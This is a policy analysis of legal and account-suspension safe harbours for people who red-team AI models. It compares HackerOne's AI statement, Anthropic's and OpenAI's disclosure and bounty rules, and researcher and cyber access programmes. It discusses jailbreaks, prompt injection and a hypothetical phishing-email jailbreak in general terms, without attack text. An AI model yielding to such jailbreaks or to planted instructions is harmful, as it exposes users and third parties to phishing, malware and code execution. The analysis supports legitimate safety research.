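### How a provider would recognise a researcher

A promise not to suspend accounts is harder to keep than a promise not to sue. A court can examine a researcher's conduct afterwards, so a promise not to sue needs no advance screening, but a provider deciding on a suspension often has to judge quickly whether to trust someone it knows little about. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to make that decision easier.

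One option is to let universities, government bodies or civil society organisations vet the researchers. Each organisation would have its own API keys, the credentials that let software send requests to a model. The provider could then trace any misuse to the organisation, which would be accountable for it. The University of Michigan already acts as a go-between for research on Meta's social media data. The paper acknowledges that the arrangement would work badly if companies chose only a few partners or excluded their critics. It therefore proposes that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing resources with researchers, help choose the partners.

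The other way combines registration with appeals. Before starting, a researcher would fill in a form naming the investigators, their institution, their API key, the timetable and the prohibited topics the study would touch on. If the provider's systems flagged an account, staff would look for a matching form, and could suspend the account if they found none. If they found one, they would check three things:

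- whether the account belonged to a recognised research institution;
- whether the violations matched the registered topics and dates;
- whether the researcher had broken the disclosure rules, for instance by publishing early.

A provider that still had doubts could suspend the account, but would then give its reasons to the institution or the project's supervisor. The researcher could appeal, ideally to an impartial outsider, and get a decision within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

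In early 2024, giving reasons would have been a change for most of the seven companies the paper compared. Only Google and Inflection gave users any explanation of enforcement, and the paper found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

Registration would help the careful tester who sends the same forbidden request hundreds of times, because the provider could see that the traffic matched a plan. However, it would protect fewer people than the legal promise, which covers anyone who behaves properly. Southen, one of the paper's authors, might have failed the test it proposes, because the paper lists no institution for him. Pliny, the pseudonymous jailbreaker whom OpenAI banned for a day in 2025, would almost certainly have failed it.

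### HackerOne's AI safe harbour, clause by clause

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) announced a safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt for their reporting programmes. It builds on the company's 2022 statement for software security, and comparing the two shows what AI research needs and what HackerOne left out.

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* protects good-faith testing, investigation or correction of "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome" in an AI system. HackerOne's older *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement* covers only a "security flaw or vulnerability", the same phrase that makes the Justice Department's charging policy hard to apply to AI. A chatbot that gives women worse career advice clearly fits the new wording. The new definition also drops the word "solely", so a researcher may also have other reasons for the test, such as wanting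 to publish. Both statements require the researcher to design the work to avoid harm and to use the findings primarily for security or safety.

The new definition is narrower in one respect. The older text covers findings that make a class of products or services safer, whereas the AI text refers to the safety of "the AI system, or those who use such AI system". Read literally, that excludes people who never use the system, such as an artist whose work an image generator copies or a woman whose face appears in a fake nude. A company could argue for this reading, though a sensible one probably would not insist on it, since fixing those faults arguably makes the system itself safer.

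The statement's examples of conduct that may not qualify include withholding findings until someone pays, doing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data, and copying the system to build a competing product. The older statement has no equivalent of the last example, which addresses AI companies' worry that a rival could collect a model's answers in bulk, train its own model on them and claim it was doing research.

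A company that adopts the statement declares good-faith AI research to be authorised. It promises not to sue the researcher or "report" them (presumably to the authorities), even if they bypass the system's technical protections. The older statement contains much the same promise, but the AI version applies to research "reported to us while this program is active", while the older one requires only that the researcher do the work during that time and try in good faith to follow the programme's guidelines. Someone who tests a model, finds nothing wrong and reports nothing may therefore have less protection than someone who finds a serious flaw. The condition also fits poorly with guidance in which HackerOne warns that tying protection to terms accepted on submission can leave the status of earlier testing uncertain.

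The adopter also exempts the research, "on a limited basis", from any part of its terms or usage policy that might interfere with it. The statement does not define "limited", but the word presumably means that the researcher must still obey the rest of the terms.

If someone else brings legal action, the company will take steps to make it known that the research was done in good faith, provided the researcher asks and the company has the information. The older statement has neither condition. The company promises to vouch for the researcher but not to pay their legal costs, and the same is true of the corresponding clause in the 2024 draft.

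Finally, the statement covers only systems that the adopter owns or controls. This matters for the many businesses whose chatbots run on another company's model. A bank could invite researchers to test its chatbot and exempt them from its own terms, but not from the model provider's. If the provider flagged the tests as misuse, the bank might lose its own access. OpenAI's rules allow this when a business has not labelled its individual users.

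The statement has no clause on account suspensions, the reasons for them, or appeals. A researcher could argue that a company can't punish them for violating a usage policy from which it has exempted them. That is a fair argument, but an automated system may close the account before anyone hears it. The statement adopts only the legal half of what Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre proposed in 2024, although HackerOne lists their memo to Congress among the recommendations with which the statement is aligned.

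### Which AI providers have adopted it?

No leading AI provider is publicly known to have adopted HackerOne's AI statement. HackerOne named no adopters at launch, though it mentioned Anthropic as a customer of its services in general. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond when CyberScoop asked for comment on the launch.

Anthropic runs its bug bounty on HackerOne. In HackerOne's record of the policy that Anthropic published on 7 May 2026, the fields for both safe harbours are blank. The record therefore showed no sign that Anthropic had adopted either one, though a blank field is not a refusal and Anthropic may have changed it since. The policy also excludes jailbreaks and harmful output from the programme and asks people to report them by email instead.

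Even a displayed safe harbour can be misleading. HackerOne's records marked an older Anthropic disclosure programme, now closed (Anthropic, 2026), as protected by the Gold Standard statement, but the programme's own text gave Anthropic "final and sole discretion" to judge good faith. HackerOne advises organisations not to do this. It also notes that adopting a safe harbour does not change which systems a programme covers, so a company could display the AI badge while keeping its main chatbot out of scope.

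Adoption may well be slow. HackerOne switches on the security statement by default for new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI one. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), an informal count by the maker of an automated hacking tool, found the security statement in 171 of 590 programmes (29 per cent). That was about three and a half years after the statement was launched. The raw data are private and the audit did not count the AI statement, so the figure is only a rough guide.

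### Would abusers hide behind it?

The most obvious objection is that abusers would claim to be researchers. Someone who wanted malware could register a plausible study, and a provider that had promised not to suspend researchers might hesitate when it needed to act quickly. The damage could also be permanent, because closing an account does not undo a model's explanation of how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

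Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what the person did, judged afterwards. An abuser who called their work research would gain nothing, because they would have broken the conditions. This argument comes from a proposal by the Knight First Amendment Institute for research on social media.

The reply holds for the legal promise, because a company could still sue someone who used a jailbreak to attack a hospital, and the threat of a lawsuit over its terms of service probably would not have deterred that person. It does not hold for the technical promise, because a suspension has to stop misuse while it is happening. For this reason, the paper suggests that providers may need to review exemptions in advance. It predicts that its registration scheme would exclude "the vast majority of malicious actors", but does not test this. The scheme would probably deter most casual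 abusers, but it would not stop a dishonest member of a respected laboratory or someone who had stolen the laboratory's API key.

Proponents make a stronger case when they criticise the present arrangement. An abuser with a disposable account loses little when a provider closes it, but a researcher may lose access that several other projects depend on. The threat of suspension can therefore deter honest researchers more than abusers looking for the same flaw.

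### Harmful output from honest tests

A successful test can produce exactly what an attacker wants. If a researcher gets a model to write working malware, good intentions don't make that malware any less dangerous. Someone could steal it from the researcher's computer, or a careless colleague could publish it. A study that measures how often a safeguard fails may produce hundreds of such files.

Proponents usually reply that adversaries will find the flaws anyway and that researchers must follow strict rules. This is convincing for most subjects, because a racist insult or a copied cartoon character does little damage in a researcher's files. It is much less convincing for weapons, where a single detailed answer could be dangerous. The 2024 draft's rule on deleting data also leaves a gap, because it covers other people's data but not the model's harmful output.

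Cohere, a Canadian AI company, already had a better rule at the time. According to Longpre and colleagues, it allowed adversarial testing but required testers to report prohibited output immediately and use that output only to document the result responsibly. A safe harbour could include the same rule without burdening researchers much.

A provider could also leave its safeguards on. The technical promise in the 2024 draft concerns penalties on accounts, so a provider could block an answer about pathogens without closing the researcher's account. The researcher would learn that the safeguard had worked, which is often what they wanted to find out. This seems a reasonable compromise for the most dangerous subjects, though it would not satisfy everyone, since Longpre and colleagues also count rate limits as a technical obstacle to research.

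### What a provider cannot waive

A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. The studio that owns the copyright in a film has made no promise to a researcher who prompts an image generator into reproducing a frame from it, and neither has a person whose private details a model reveals. The company's permission does not change the criminal law either, as the example of child abuse images showed. The term "safe harbour" may therefore lead researchers to think they are better protected than they are.

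The proponents concede all of this. Longpre and colleagues say that a company's promise would cover civil but not criminal liability, and they recommend that governments issue guidelines and, where appropriate, their own safe harbours for testing that involves illegal content. HackerOne states the limit on third parties in the text itself. The objection is correct and is a reason to describe the protection accurately, but a company can still give up its own claims.

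A company can also reduce the risk that third parties will sue a researcher. GitHub, which hosts software projects, passes details of a security report to another affected company only after telling the researcher and getting a commitment that the other company will not sue. It shares the researcher's name only with written permission. An AI provider could do the same when a jailbreak reported to it also works on a competitor's model.

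### The cost of vetting

A safe harbour needs people to read proposals, check affiliations and decide appeals, and reviewing a virology study requires knowledge of virology. The number of cases could be enormous. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals of all kinds in the first half of 2026, and under a technical safe harbour any banned user would have a reason to claim to be doing research. AI also makes it easy to write a convincing research proposal. Bug bounties already have a similar problem. According to pwnkit, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided to close their bounty after a flood of poor AI-written reports.

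Longpre and colleagues accept that access programmes may already have backlogs because companies understaff them. They propose that universities and non-profit organisations share the work in return for wider access. This moves much of the cost to organisations that may have less money than the providers, and also makes them responsible for misuse. A university's lawyers might approve only the mildest projects, which would bring back the caution that the scheme was supposed to remove. The Michigan precedent is only partly reassuring, because it concerns access to social media data rather than tests that can generate dangerous material.

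Almost all of this cost comes from the technical promise. A company doesn't need reviewers to promise not to sue, so the expense of vetting is a poor reason to refuse the legal promise. It better justifies introducing the technical promise gradually, starting with institutions that already supervise sensitive research.

### Who decides what good faith is?

Every version of a safe harbour protects only good-faith research, so its value depends heavily on who decides what counts as good faith. Anthropic's bounty policy promises not to sue people who, "in our sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow the rules, though it says the company will generally presume good faith if researchers keep to its guidelines. Even so, a company embarrassed by a finding could decide that the researcher had never qualified. Longpre and colleagues criticised similar wording at Anthropic and Meta in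 2024, and called removing "sole discretion" the most important condition of a legal safe harbour.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the decision to the provider. The provider can see the account's full history and links to other accounts, and may have threat information it cannot share. It also has to act quickly, and will get much of the blame if a supposed researcher turns out to be building a weapon. An outside panel would know less and might be too willing to restore access.

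These are good reasons to let the provider act first, but not to give it the final decision. A provider has an interest in discouraging bad publicity, and may trust people it already knows more than equally careful strangers. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's access programmes.

HackerOne takes a middle position in its guidance. The company should not decide alone; the two sides should try to agree and, if they cannot, look to best practices and standards. This might work for conventional software bugs, where customs are well established, but the 2024 paper found that AI researchers differed widely on whether to warn a company before publishing and whether to release their prompts. HackerOne also names nobody to settle disagreements, and because its guidance is separate from the statement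 that companies adopt, a researcher may struggle to hold a company to it.

In a lawsuit, a court can decide independently whether the researcher met the conditions. A clause that gives the provider sole discretion weakens that safeguard, because the provider can argue that its own opinion was the condition. Account bans get no independent review unless the provider arranges it. The fairest arrangement would probably let the provider suspend an account on suspicion, then have an outside reviewer see the provider's evidence in confidence and decide whether to restore the account. Thirty days is still a long wait for a researcher whose other work depends on the account, so the reviewer should be able to restore access for unrelated projects in the meantime. The provider should not be able to replace a reviewer who keeps ruling against it.

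## What do AI companies' disclosure policies protect today?

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer a legal safe harbour to people who look for security faults in their systems. OpenAI extends it to research on how its models behave, but Anthropic does not. Neither company commits to keeping the researcher's account open, although people who test models have more reason to fear a ban than a lawsuit.

### Anthropic's two policies

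Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated on 14 February 2025, is on its website, and its bug bounty policy, dated 7 May 2026, is on HackerOne. The safe-harbour clause is almost identical in both. Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action over someone's research or disclosure if it decides that they made a good-faith effort to follow the policy. They must report their findings unconditionally, without threats or extortion. The promise is also "subject to Anthropic's compliance with applicable laws and legal obligations", which presumably means that Anthropic would still obey a court order or make a legally required report.

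Anthropic's policy lacks several protections a lawyer would look for. It doesn't declare the research authorised, although such a declaration would help a researcher facing a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). It also doesn't waive the parts of Anthropic's terms that forbid the work, or offer to vouch for a researcher if someone else sues them.

Anthropic briefly offered more than this, through a disclosure programme that it has since closed. In the programme's earliest recorded text, from 6 August 2024, Anthropic treated research that followed the rules as "authorized conduct" and promised to make that known if a third party took legal action against a researcher. Four weeks later it replaced this text with the current clause. The August version looks like a template and calls the company "Anthropic (VDP)", so Anthropic may not have considered the wording carefully. That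 version was also much stricter about publication, since researchers needed the company's consent to discuss even a resolved vulnerability.

Both of Anthropic's current policies concern infrastructure vulnerabilities. The one on its website excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and problems with the content of prompts and responses. The bounty policy excludes hallucinations (confident but false answers), jailbreaks and harmful content. The safe harbour covers research that follows the policy, so it probably does not cover testing that the policy excludes.

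A researcher could argue the opposite, because Anthropic asks people to report jailbreaks in enough detail for its staff to replicate them, and it would be odd to invite a report and then sue over the work behind it. That argument might well impress a judge, but inviting reports is not the same as authorising people to search for jailbreaks. In its bounty policy, Anthropic addresses people who "encounter" a jailbreak, which better describes someone who finds one by chance than someone who searches for one deliberately.

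Deleting the exclusion would not be enough to protect model research, because Anthropic wrote the other conditions for people who test websites:

- Researchers must test for the "sole purpose" of finding a vulnerability and reporting it to Anthropic. An academic usually also wants to write a paper.
- They must exploit a flaw no further than they need to in order to prove that it exists. Measuring how often a jailbreak works goes well beyond that.
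- They must avoid tools that generate a lot of traffic, which is how automated red teaming works.
- They may not keep any data they collect. Read literally, that includes the transcripts, which are the evidence.

Anthropic can change either policy at any time. The version that applies to a vulnerability is the one in force when the researcher discloses it, not when they tested for it, so someone who spends three months on a study may have to report it under different rules from those in force when they began.

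Anthropic's position on publication is unclear. In both policies it fully supports researchers' right to disclose vulnerabilities publicly and asks only to coordinate the timing. Yet on its website it requires them not to disclose anything until they have "prior written notice", and in the bounty policy it asks them to wait for "written confirmation". Anthropic sets no deadline for sending either, so it could delay publication indefinitely by not replying.

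The terms have become friendlier, though. As late as October 2024, the closed programme required "prior written approval", which implies that Anthropic could refuse. On its website, Anthropic still lists waiting for notice among its conditions for presuming good faith. In May 2026 it moved the equivalent request into a separate section of the bounty policy and began it with "please". A researcher who publishes early could still lose the safe harbour, which covers only people who disclose as the policy requires.

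Neither policy mentions account suspensions. Participants in the bounty must open accounts with an email address from HackerOne and add their HackerOne username to their requests, which helps Anthropic investigate and confirm reports. Anthropic could also use these identifiers to avoid suspending researchers' accounts, which would partly solve the problem of telling researchers from abusers, at least for people already registered with HackerOne. But it hasn't promised to do this, and the bounty excludes jailbreaks.

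### One jailbreak, from discovery to publication

Suppose a doctoral student with an ordinary Claude subscription wants to know whether the model will write phishing emails. She finds a jailbreak, repeats it to see how reliably it works, and reports it to Anthropic.

The safe harbour probably does not apply when she first finds the jailbreak, because she is doing the adversarial testing that Anthropic excludes. Neither policy protects her account. The word "encounter" suggests an accidental discovery, but it is unclear whether she would be better off if she had found the jailbreak that way. In that case, she would hardly need a safe harbour for research.

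She then sends the request 200 times over a weekend. This slightly weakens her legal position, because she has gone well beyond the minimum needed to prove that the flaw exists. Her account is also most at risk at this stage. But Anthropic wants enough detail to replicate the problem, and a single transcript may not provide it. Neither policy gives guidance on how many repetitions are reasonable.

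Reporting the jailbreak does not bring her under the safe harbour. Anthropic gives a different email address for jailbreaks in each of its two policies, so she has to choose between them. In both policies, the company promises to take all good-faith reports seriously, acknowledge submissions within three business days and protect the reporter's name. It is unclear whether the last two promises apply to model flaws reported by email. By reporting the jailbreak, she also tells Anthropic that she has broken the usage policy, and the company doesn't promise to disregard that when it decides what to do about her account.

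If she wants to publish, she must work out whether the rule about waiting, which covers a "discovered vulnerability", applies to her. If a jailbreak isn't a vulnerability under the policy, she has no duty to wait and no protection if she publishes. If it is one, she should wait, but she also has a good claim to the safe harbour, because Anthropic could hardly hold her to the waiting rule while denying her the protection that goes with it.

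She is best protected if the jailbreak also works on another company's model. Anthropic encourages researchers to report shared vulnerabilities separately to each affected company, and promises that it "will never attempt to restrict such disclosures".

Anthropic would be very unlikely to sue this student, who did no damage and told the company about a flaw. The realistic risk is that an automated system closes her account during the weekend of testing, before she reports the flaw.

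### OpenAI's broader promise

The same student would have a better legal position with OpenAI. In the rules of its security bounty on Bugcrowd, OpenAI promises safe-harbour protection for "model issues research conducted in accordance with this policy". The rules are undated, so it is unclear how long this wording has applied or whether OpenAI has since changed it.

OpenAI's policy promises to protect model research but calls jailbreaks "strictly out of scope". The more sensible reading of that phrase is that OpenAI will not pay for a jailbreak or accept it through Bugcrowd. It could also be read as denying protection to model research, because researchers must test only systems that are in scope. But then the promise would protect almost nobody, and courts generally try not to read a clause in a way that leaves it with no effect.

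Another clause could be as useful to a researcher as the safe harbour itself. It requires participants to follow OpenAI's other agreements, but gives the bounty rules precedence if they are inconsistent. If OpenAI accused a researcher of breaking its usage policy, she could reply that the bounty rules permit research on model issues and that OpenAI agreed to let those rules prevail.

The rules of engagement also define good faith by what the researcher does. She must report promptly, avoid disrupting the service or invading privacy, use only her own accounts and make no threats. OpenAI keeps "sole discretion" over how it rates a finding and what it pays, but the rules don't reserve similar discretion over good faith. In a dispute, she could show that she had followed the listed rules.

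The student is therefore probably covered for finding and reproducing the jailbreak, as long as her 200 requests don't disrupt anything. She would report it through a separate form for model behaviour. Before publishing, she would need authorisation from OpenAI's security team, which aims to give it within 90 days. Anthropic offers no timetable. Under both companies' policies, it is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a "vulnerability" that she must keep confidential.

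Her account is no safer with OpenAI than with Anthropic. OpenAI's list of commitments covers the safe harbour, cooperation on reports, timely fixes and credit for the finder, but not suspensions. The precedence clause might help her in an appeal, but it would not stop an automated system from closing her account first.

A researcher could easily miss OpenAI's safe harbour, because the obvious place to look, the *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* updated on 20 November 2025, contains no safe-harbour wording. The policy refers readers to the bounty programme for detailed rules and requires anyone who reports a security incident to share the information unconditionally. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks from its policy on CVEs, the standard public identifiers for software vulnerabilities, so a jailbreak gets no identifier under that policy that other companies or researchers could look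 up.

On 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a bounty for safety problems that are not security vulnerabilities, such as hidden instructions that hijack a user's AI agent. Ordinary jailbreaks remain out of scope too, apart from occasional private campaigns. The announcement contains no promise about lawsuits or accounts, but SecurityWeek reported that the programme follows the same rules as the security bounty, with several additions, so the safe harbour probably also covers this programme.

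### Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Huawei

There is less evidence on the other large providers, and most of it dates from 2024 or 2025. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a study of 264 AI companies, quotes from many of these providers' policies.

Google has a separate reward programme for abuse risks, but it rejects jailbreaks, arguing that they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. It accepts reports of model extraction, in which someone copies a model's design or weights (the numbers it learns in training), because these are valuable intellectual property. The student's phishing jailbreak would therefore probably not qualify, even though the emails could harm people who have never used Google's model. It is also unclear whether Google had a safe harbour in 2024. Longpre and colleagues' main text lists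 Google among the companies that had one, but their appendix records none.

Microsoft explains more carefully than most companies which AI flaws it accepts reports of. It has a severity table for them, and defines one kind as an input that produces a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output". That definition fits an image classifier that always mistakes a certain altered photograph for something else, but not a jailbreak that works one time in three.

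In 2024, Meta's safe harbour covered security research and some privacy and security problems in its Llama 2 model, such as extracting training data. Meta alone could decide who qualified. By 2025, one of its reasons for rejecting an AI report was that the flaw could not be reproduced consistently, which is difficult to do with most jailbreaks. The student could avoid the account problem by downloading Llama, though Longpre and colleagues warned that Meta could revoke the right to use even its downloadable models.

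In 2025, the Chinese technology company Huawei had a disclosure policy that did not mention AI flaws. The student could have reported her jailbreak, but she would have had no guidance on testing and no assurance that Huawei would accept the report. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, was not in the 2024 comparison, and Piao and colleagues do not discuss its policy, so neither study shows whether xAI protects people who test Grok.

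The table sets out the terms for each company. A dash means that neither study reports the term.

| Provider and version | Legal promise | Account promise | Model flaws in scope | Who decides good faith | Terms on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, website policy, 14 February 2025 | No legal action over research that follows the policy | None | No | Anthropic alone | Wait for written notice; no deadline |
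| Anthropic, bounty policy, 7 May 2026 | Same | None | No | Anthropic alone | Wait for written confirmation; no deadline |
| OpenAI, security bounty, undated | Safe harbour, including for model research | None listed | Not for reward, but the safe harbour covers research on them | The rules list the required conduct | Wait for authorisation; OpenAI aims for 90 days |
| Google, 2024 and 2025 | Unclear in 2024 | – | Model extraction, but not jailbreaks | – | – |
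| Microsoft, 2025 | – | – | Some, with written definitions | – | – |
| Meta, 2024 and 2025 | Safe harbour for security research in 2024 | – | Some privacy and security flaws in Llama 2 | Meta alone in 2024 | – |
| Huawei, 2025 | – | – | Not mentioned | – | – |

### What has changed since 2024

The best baseline is a March 2024 comparison by Longpre and colleagues, which covered the main systems of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. All seven companies had a usage policy, but none had a full legal safe harbour for research on model flaws. OpenAI came closest. Anthropic and Meta protected security research at their own discretion, and Cohere allowed adversarial testing without offering a safe harbour. Inflection and Midjourney had no such provisions.

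The paper also found that only OpenAI and Anthropic gave significant detail about how they enforced their usage policies, and that only OpenAI and Meta let researchers see more than a model's finished answers. OpenAI provided the model's scores for the five most likely next words, and Meta released the weights.

Anthropic has changed its appeals process more than its legal promise. Longpre and colleagues found no appeals process there in 2024, but a banned researcher can now at least ask for the account back. Anthropic still has the final say on what counts as good faith, in the exact wording that the 2024 paper criticised, and it still excludes adversarial testing. It has rewritten its policies several times since then without dropping that wording.

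OpenAI's main legal concession is still the January 2024 extension of its safe harbour. Its 2026 safety bounty usefully widened the range of flaws it will pay for, but the announcement added no protection for the people who find them. The clearest written promise about researchers' accounts is in the EU's code of practice, and the companies' disclosure pages don't mention it.

### Disclosure policies at 264 AI companies

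Piao and colleagues studied how the wider industry handles reports of AI flaws. They took lists of AI products in nine categories from Gartner, a market research company, and removed duplicates to get 264 companies. The companies range from developers of large models to sellers of coding assistants or data analysis tools. They then looked for each company's disclosure policy through search engines, on bounty platforms, and in the standard file that websites use to publish security contacts.

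The researchers found policies at 168 of the 264 companies. Of all 264, 40 per cent ran a bug bounty, 16 per cent had a disclosure programme without payment, and 8 per cent (21 companies) gave only a contact address or something similar. The other 96, or 36 per cent, had no channel. The researchers may have missed a few channels, but they checked at least three places for each company, and someone with a flaw to report would probably have had just as much trouble finding them.

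Only 48 companies mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. The researchers divided the relevant passages into 422 pieces and sorted them by subject. Two researchers first sorted the same 100 pieces independently and agreed closely, scoring 0.816 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers also traced 205 changes to the AI terms between 2018 and August 2025. Tripadvisor made the earliest in December 2018, when it excluded its AI product from its bounty. Most of the changes came after 2023. The count doesn't include the changes OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026.

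The study divides the companies into three groups:

- Proactive companies (46, or 17 per cent) explain how to report AI flaws, or at least list the AI products or flaws they accept.
- Silent companies (115, or 44 per cent) have a channel for reports but have not updated their policies for AI.
- Restrictive companies (103, or 39 per cent) refuse AI reports or have no channel.

"Restrictive" is a misleading name for the last group, because 96 of its 103 members are companies with no disclosure channel. Only seven explicitly refused AI reports, and one of those, the bank Nubank, described its exclusion as temporary. Many of the rest may be young companies that have not yet written a policy. The counts are also slightly inconsistent, since the 46 proactive companies and the seven that refused AI reports make 53, but only 48 companies supposedly mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The difference is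 too small to affect the overall pattern.

A company may also fix AI flaws that its policy does not mention. The policy of Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, did not mention them, but the company had fixed at least one that let an attacker run code by planting instructions for the assistant, though a researcher could not have known in advance that it would.

The study groups companies by how clearly they invite and handle reports, so a "proactive" company may still not protect the researchers who send them. Anthropic is among the nine "active supporters", the most welcoming kind of proactive company. OpenAI is among the eight "back channel" companies, which exclude AI flaws from their main programmes but accept reports of them elsewhere. Yet OpenAI extends its legal safe harbour to model research, while Anthropic's disclosure policies exclude such research.

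The study's percentages for each type of flaw are also easy to misread, because each is a share of only the policies that mention that flaw. The eligibility rate for jailbreaks is 27 per cent because, of the 11 policies that mentioned them, three accepted them and eight excluded them. Those three companies are about 1 per cent of the 264 in the study.

Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for a model to follow, was in scope in 10 of 14 mentions (71 per cent). Harmful or insecure output was in scope in 10 of 22 mentions (45 per cent), and hallucinations in 1 of 7 (14 per cent). Flaws that companies defined by the damage to a system, such as access to another customer's data, were in scope in 29 of 32 mentions (91 per cent).

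The numbers are small, but companies accept an AI flaw much more readily when it resembles an ordinary security fault than when the problem is what the model says. The most common reasons for excluding flaws were that they had no demonstrable impact (eight companies) or that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Five companies objected that such flaws could not be reproduced reliably, and two that they could not be patched.

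Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour section in 67 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI and 18 per cent of those that did not. That is about 54 companies, or one in five of the sample. The researchers identified these sections mainly by their headings and did not report how many covered research on model behaviour. Anthropic's policy also has a section headed "Safe Harbor", so the number of companies that would protect the student with the phishing jailbreak is probably much smaller.

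## How can a researcher get permission to break a usage policy?

Some researchers ask AI companies for permission to attack a model's safeguards, such as Claude's, to test whether they work. Others need permission to use the model for work that looks criminal, such as penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own networks. Providers have built large application schemes for penetration testers and other security professionals, but offer much less to people who test the models' safeguards.

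A safeguard tester wants the provider to leave the safeguards on, because she is studying them, and to let her keep her account while she attacks them. A penetration tester wants the provider to loosen the safeguards, and often isn't breaking the usage policy at all. The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* in force since 12 November 2026 bans breaking into computer systems but exempts security research on systems that the user owns or has the owner's authorisation to test. That exemption applies only to the section on hacking. A different section bans jailbreaking "without prior authorization" but does not explain how to get authorisation.

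Anthropic's "Red Team Access" level is for people who use Claude to red-team computer networks, although the name sounds like permission to red-team Claude itself.

### Permission to attack the safeguards

The easiest support for a researcher to get from Anthropic is credit for its API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model. According to *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (16 March 2026), successful applicants to the program get $1,000 in credits, or more in rare cases. Their research has to concern AI safety or alignment (making models behave as intended), on topics that Anthropic considers a high priority. The company reviews applications on the first Monday of each month and sometimes receives thousands in a week. It doesn't reply to unsuccessful applicants.

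Participants can spend the credits only on the standard models that any customer can buy, and Anthropic states that participants are not exempt from its usage policy. Its enforcement team acts whenever an organisation's requests reach a certain rate of violations. This is awkward for red teaming, because an account used only for jailbreaks will send little except violations. Anthropic also recommends that research programmes with many members share a single account, which means one member's jailbreaking could end everyone's access.

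Anthropic suggests two alternatives to people who plan to jailbreak its models. They can use its bounty for model safety flaws or seek an exemption from the usage policy, which is only open to people who already work closely with an Anthropic employee. The employee starts an internal approval process and, if it succeeds, Anthropic labels the account "appropriately". The company doesn't explain what the label does, but presumably the enforcement team sees it and expects violations. If so, the label works much like a technical safe harbour for a small number of people.

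Anthropic gives no criteria or timetable for this approval, and its scope is unclear. The ban on jailbreaking exempts people with authorisation, but the ban on generating phishing messages has no such exception. A doctoral student who tests whether Claude will write phishing emails breaks both rules. Approval would be pointless if it covered the jailbreak but not the resulting email, so Anthropic probably means it to cover both, though a careful student would still ask for confirmation in writing.

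Organisations that test models for Anthropic before release get more access than the labelled accounts. The company reserves unreleased models for "a very limited number" of these partnerships, which are separate from the researcher programme. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, last updated on 23 July 2026, names three organisations that have evaluated its models: two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and METR, an independent group that measures what AI models can do. Anthropic also brings in outside experts to test its models on particular subjects in its usage policy. External evaluators use the API, where possible with settings that prevent the company from storing their requests and the models' answers.

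OpenAI relies less on individual exemptions, at least for legal protection, because the safe harbour in its bounty rules doesn't require a sponsor inside the company. Google's reward programme rejects jailbreaks, so it is little help to researchers who want permission to look for them.

A researcher can also go through a reseller such as OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models through one account. As of March 2026, OpenRouter's *Red Teaming* forbids red teaming without prior approval, because most providers' terms do not allow red teaming. Applicants send an email describing their research, the models and providers they want to test, the types of attack they plan to use and their timetable. OpenRouter usually answers within about five business days, and approval is at its discretion. Customers who test without approval risk bans from individual providers or from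 the whole platform.

OpenRouter's procedure resembles the registration scheme that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024. Its advantages over Anthropic's are that anyone can apply and that one application can cover several companies' models, which helps when a researcher suspects that a jailbreak works on all of them. But OpenRouter can't waive another company's terms. It says that approval lets it coordinate with providers and keep them from flagging the account, though it doesn't say whether the providers formally authorise the work.

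### Permission for security work

Safeguard classifiers often block security professionals because much of their work is dual-use, meaning that criminals do it too. A defender might write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a vulnerability, to prove that the vulnerability exists, while a criminal might write one to steal data. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber deal with this by checking who the user is. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI as shifting from restricting what its models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. In April 2026 the company planned to expand its scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

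Both companies have since divided their schemes into tiers. OpenAI introduced two tiers in August 2026, as TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported, and now calls its scheme Daybreak Access. Anthropic had a single level of access until 6 October 2026, when it announced three. The table is based on the 6 October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's online overview of Daybreak as of late November 2026.

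| Tier | Who can apply | Main checks | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Proof of identity or business registration; account security | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | The same, plus staff background checks and evidence of professional testing | Penetration testing, writing exploits |
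| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Detailed review together with the US government | Testing critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Proof of identity and, for individuals, a hardware security key | Code review, malware analysis, incident response |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | Separate approval with stronger verification | Penetration testing, writing exploits |

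Individuals can get the lowest tier fairly easily. An independent researcher who applies for Defense Access shows Anthropic a passport or similar document, describes their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Helton, whose work with Claude Code had triggered the blocks before the tiers existed, got approval a few days after he registered.

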